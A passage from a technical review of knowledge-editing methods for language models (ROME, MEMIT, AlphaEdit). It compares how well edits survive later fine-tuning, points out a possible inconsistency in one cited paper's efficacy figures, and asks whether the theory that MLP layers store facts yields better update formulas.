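Later fine-tuning weakened some edits much more than others. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA training cut the efficacy of 1,000 zsRE edits made with AlphaEdit from 93% to 50%. The efficacy of MEMIT's edits started much lower and fell only from 51% to 47%. On GPT-J, training all the weights had almost no effect on 1,000 zsRE edits made with either method. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile because it places them in directions that the preserved facts don't use, and later training doesn't maintain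 those directions.

If an edit lived entirely in the edited layers, then training only the other layers should leave it intact. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit, which had edited layers 4 to 8:

| Efficacy on CounterFact (%) | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 20 | – |
| After editing | 96 | 100 |
| After training all layers | 98 | 91 |
| After training only the edited layers | 66 | 58 |
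| After training only the unedited layers | 72 | 60 |

Training only the unedited layers did nearly as much damage as training the edited ones. (The paper's introduction says that training the unedited layers helps preserve edits, but its results show the opposite.)

The figures for training all the layers may be unreliable. They show efficacy falling only to 98%, but in the paper's main results, training the same model with LoRA after 100 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact cut efficacy from 100% to 66%. With 1,000 edits, it fell to 52%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its conclusion that training only the unedited layers is worse than training all of them needs confirmation. The finding that training the unedited layers alone damages the edits doesn't depend on that comparison.

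Cheng and colleagues think this supports the view that facts depend on coordinated patterns across many layers. They also found that later training moved the model's activations in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the edit. But when only the other layers were trained, the edited weights didn't change, so they could still hold the written information. Later layers may have stopped using it, or new contributions may have outweighed it, as in the example with Ankara and Glasgow. The result shows that an edit's effect depends on the whole model, which is compatible with the storage claim.

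The study didn't test whether edits made by fine-tuning last longer. An edit that training has spread over many layers might be harder to disturb, or it might have more places where later training can damage it.

### Does a theory of storage give a better update?

ROME's derivation treats an MLP matrix as a memory, but its formula can be justified without assuming that the matrix stores facts. Gupta and colleagues found that the formula optimizes a preservation–memorization objective, which is a sensible aim for any matrix in the model. This would also explain why ROME works at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact being edited.

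The theory can still help in practice. Wang and Veitch's simple edits worked only at the heads with accurate probes, while their trained edits worked at many others. A good location seems to matter more when the change is calculated crudely. Similarly, a good formula could matter more when little training data shows which outputs should stay the same. This would fit ROME's remaining lead over fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits.

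When Gangadhar and Stratos made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 outperformed MEMIT. MEMIT changes nearly the same region, so location is unlikely to explain the gap. Fine-tuning also received 200,000 facts to preserve, which MEMIT did not. A fair test of MEMIT's formula would have to give both methods the same data at the same layers.
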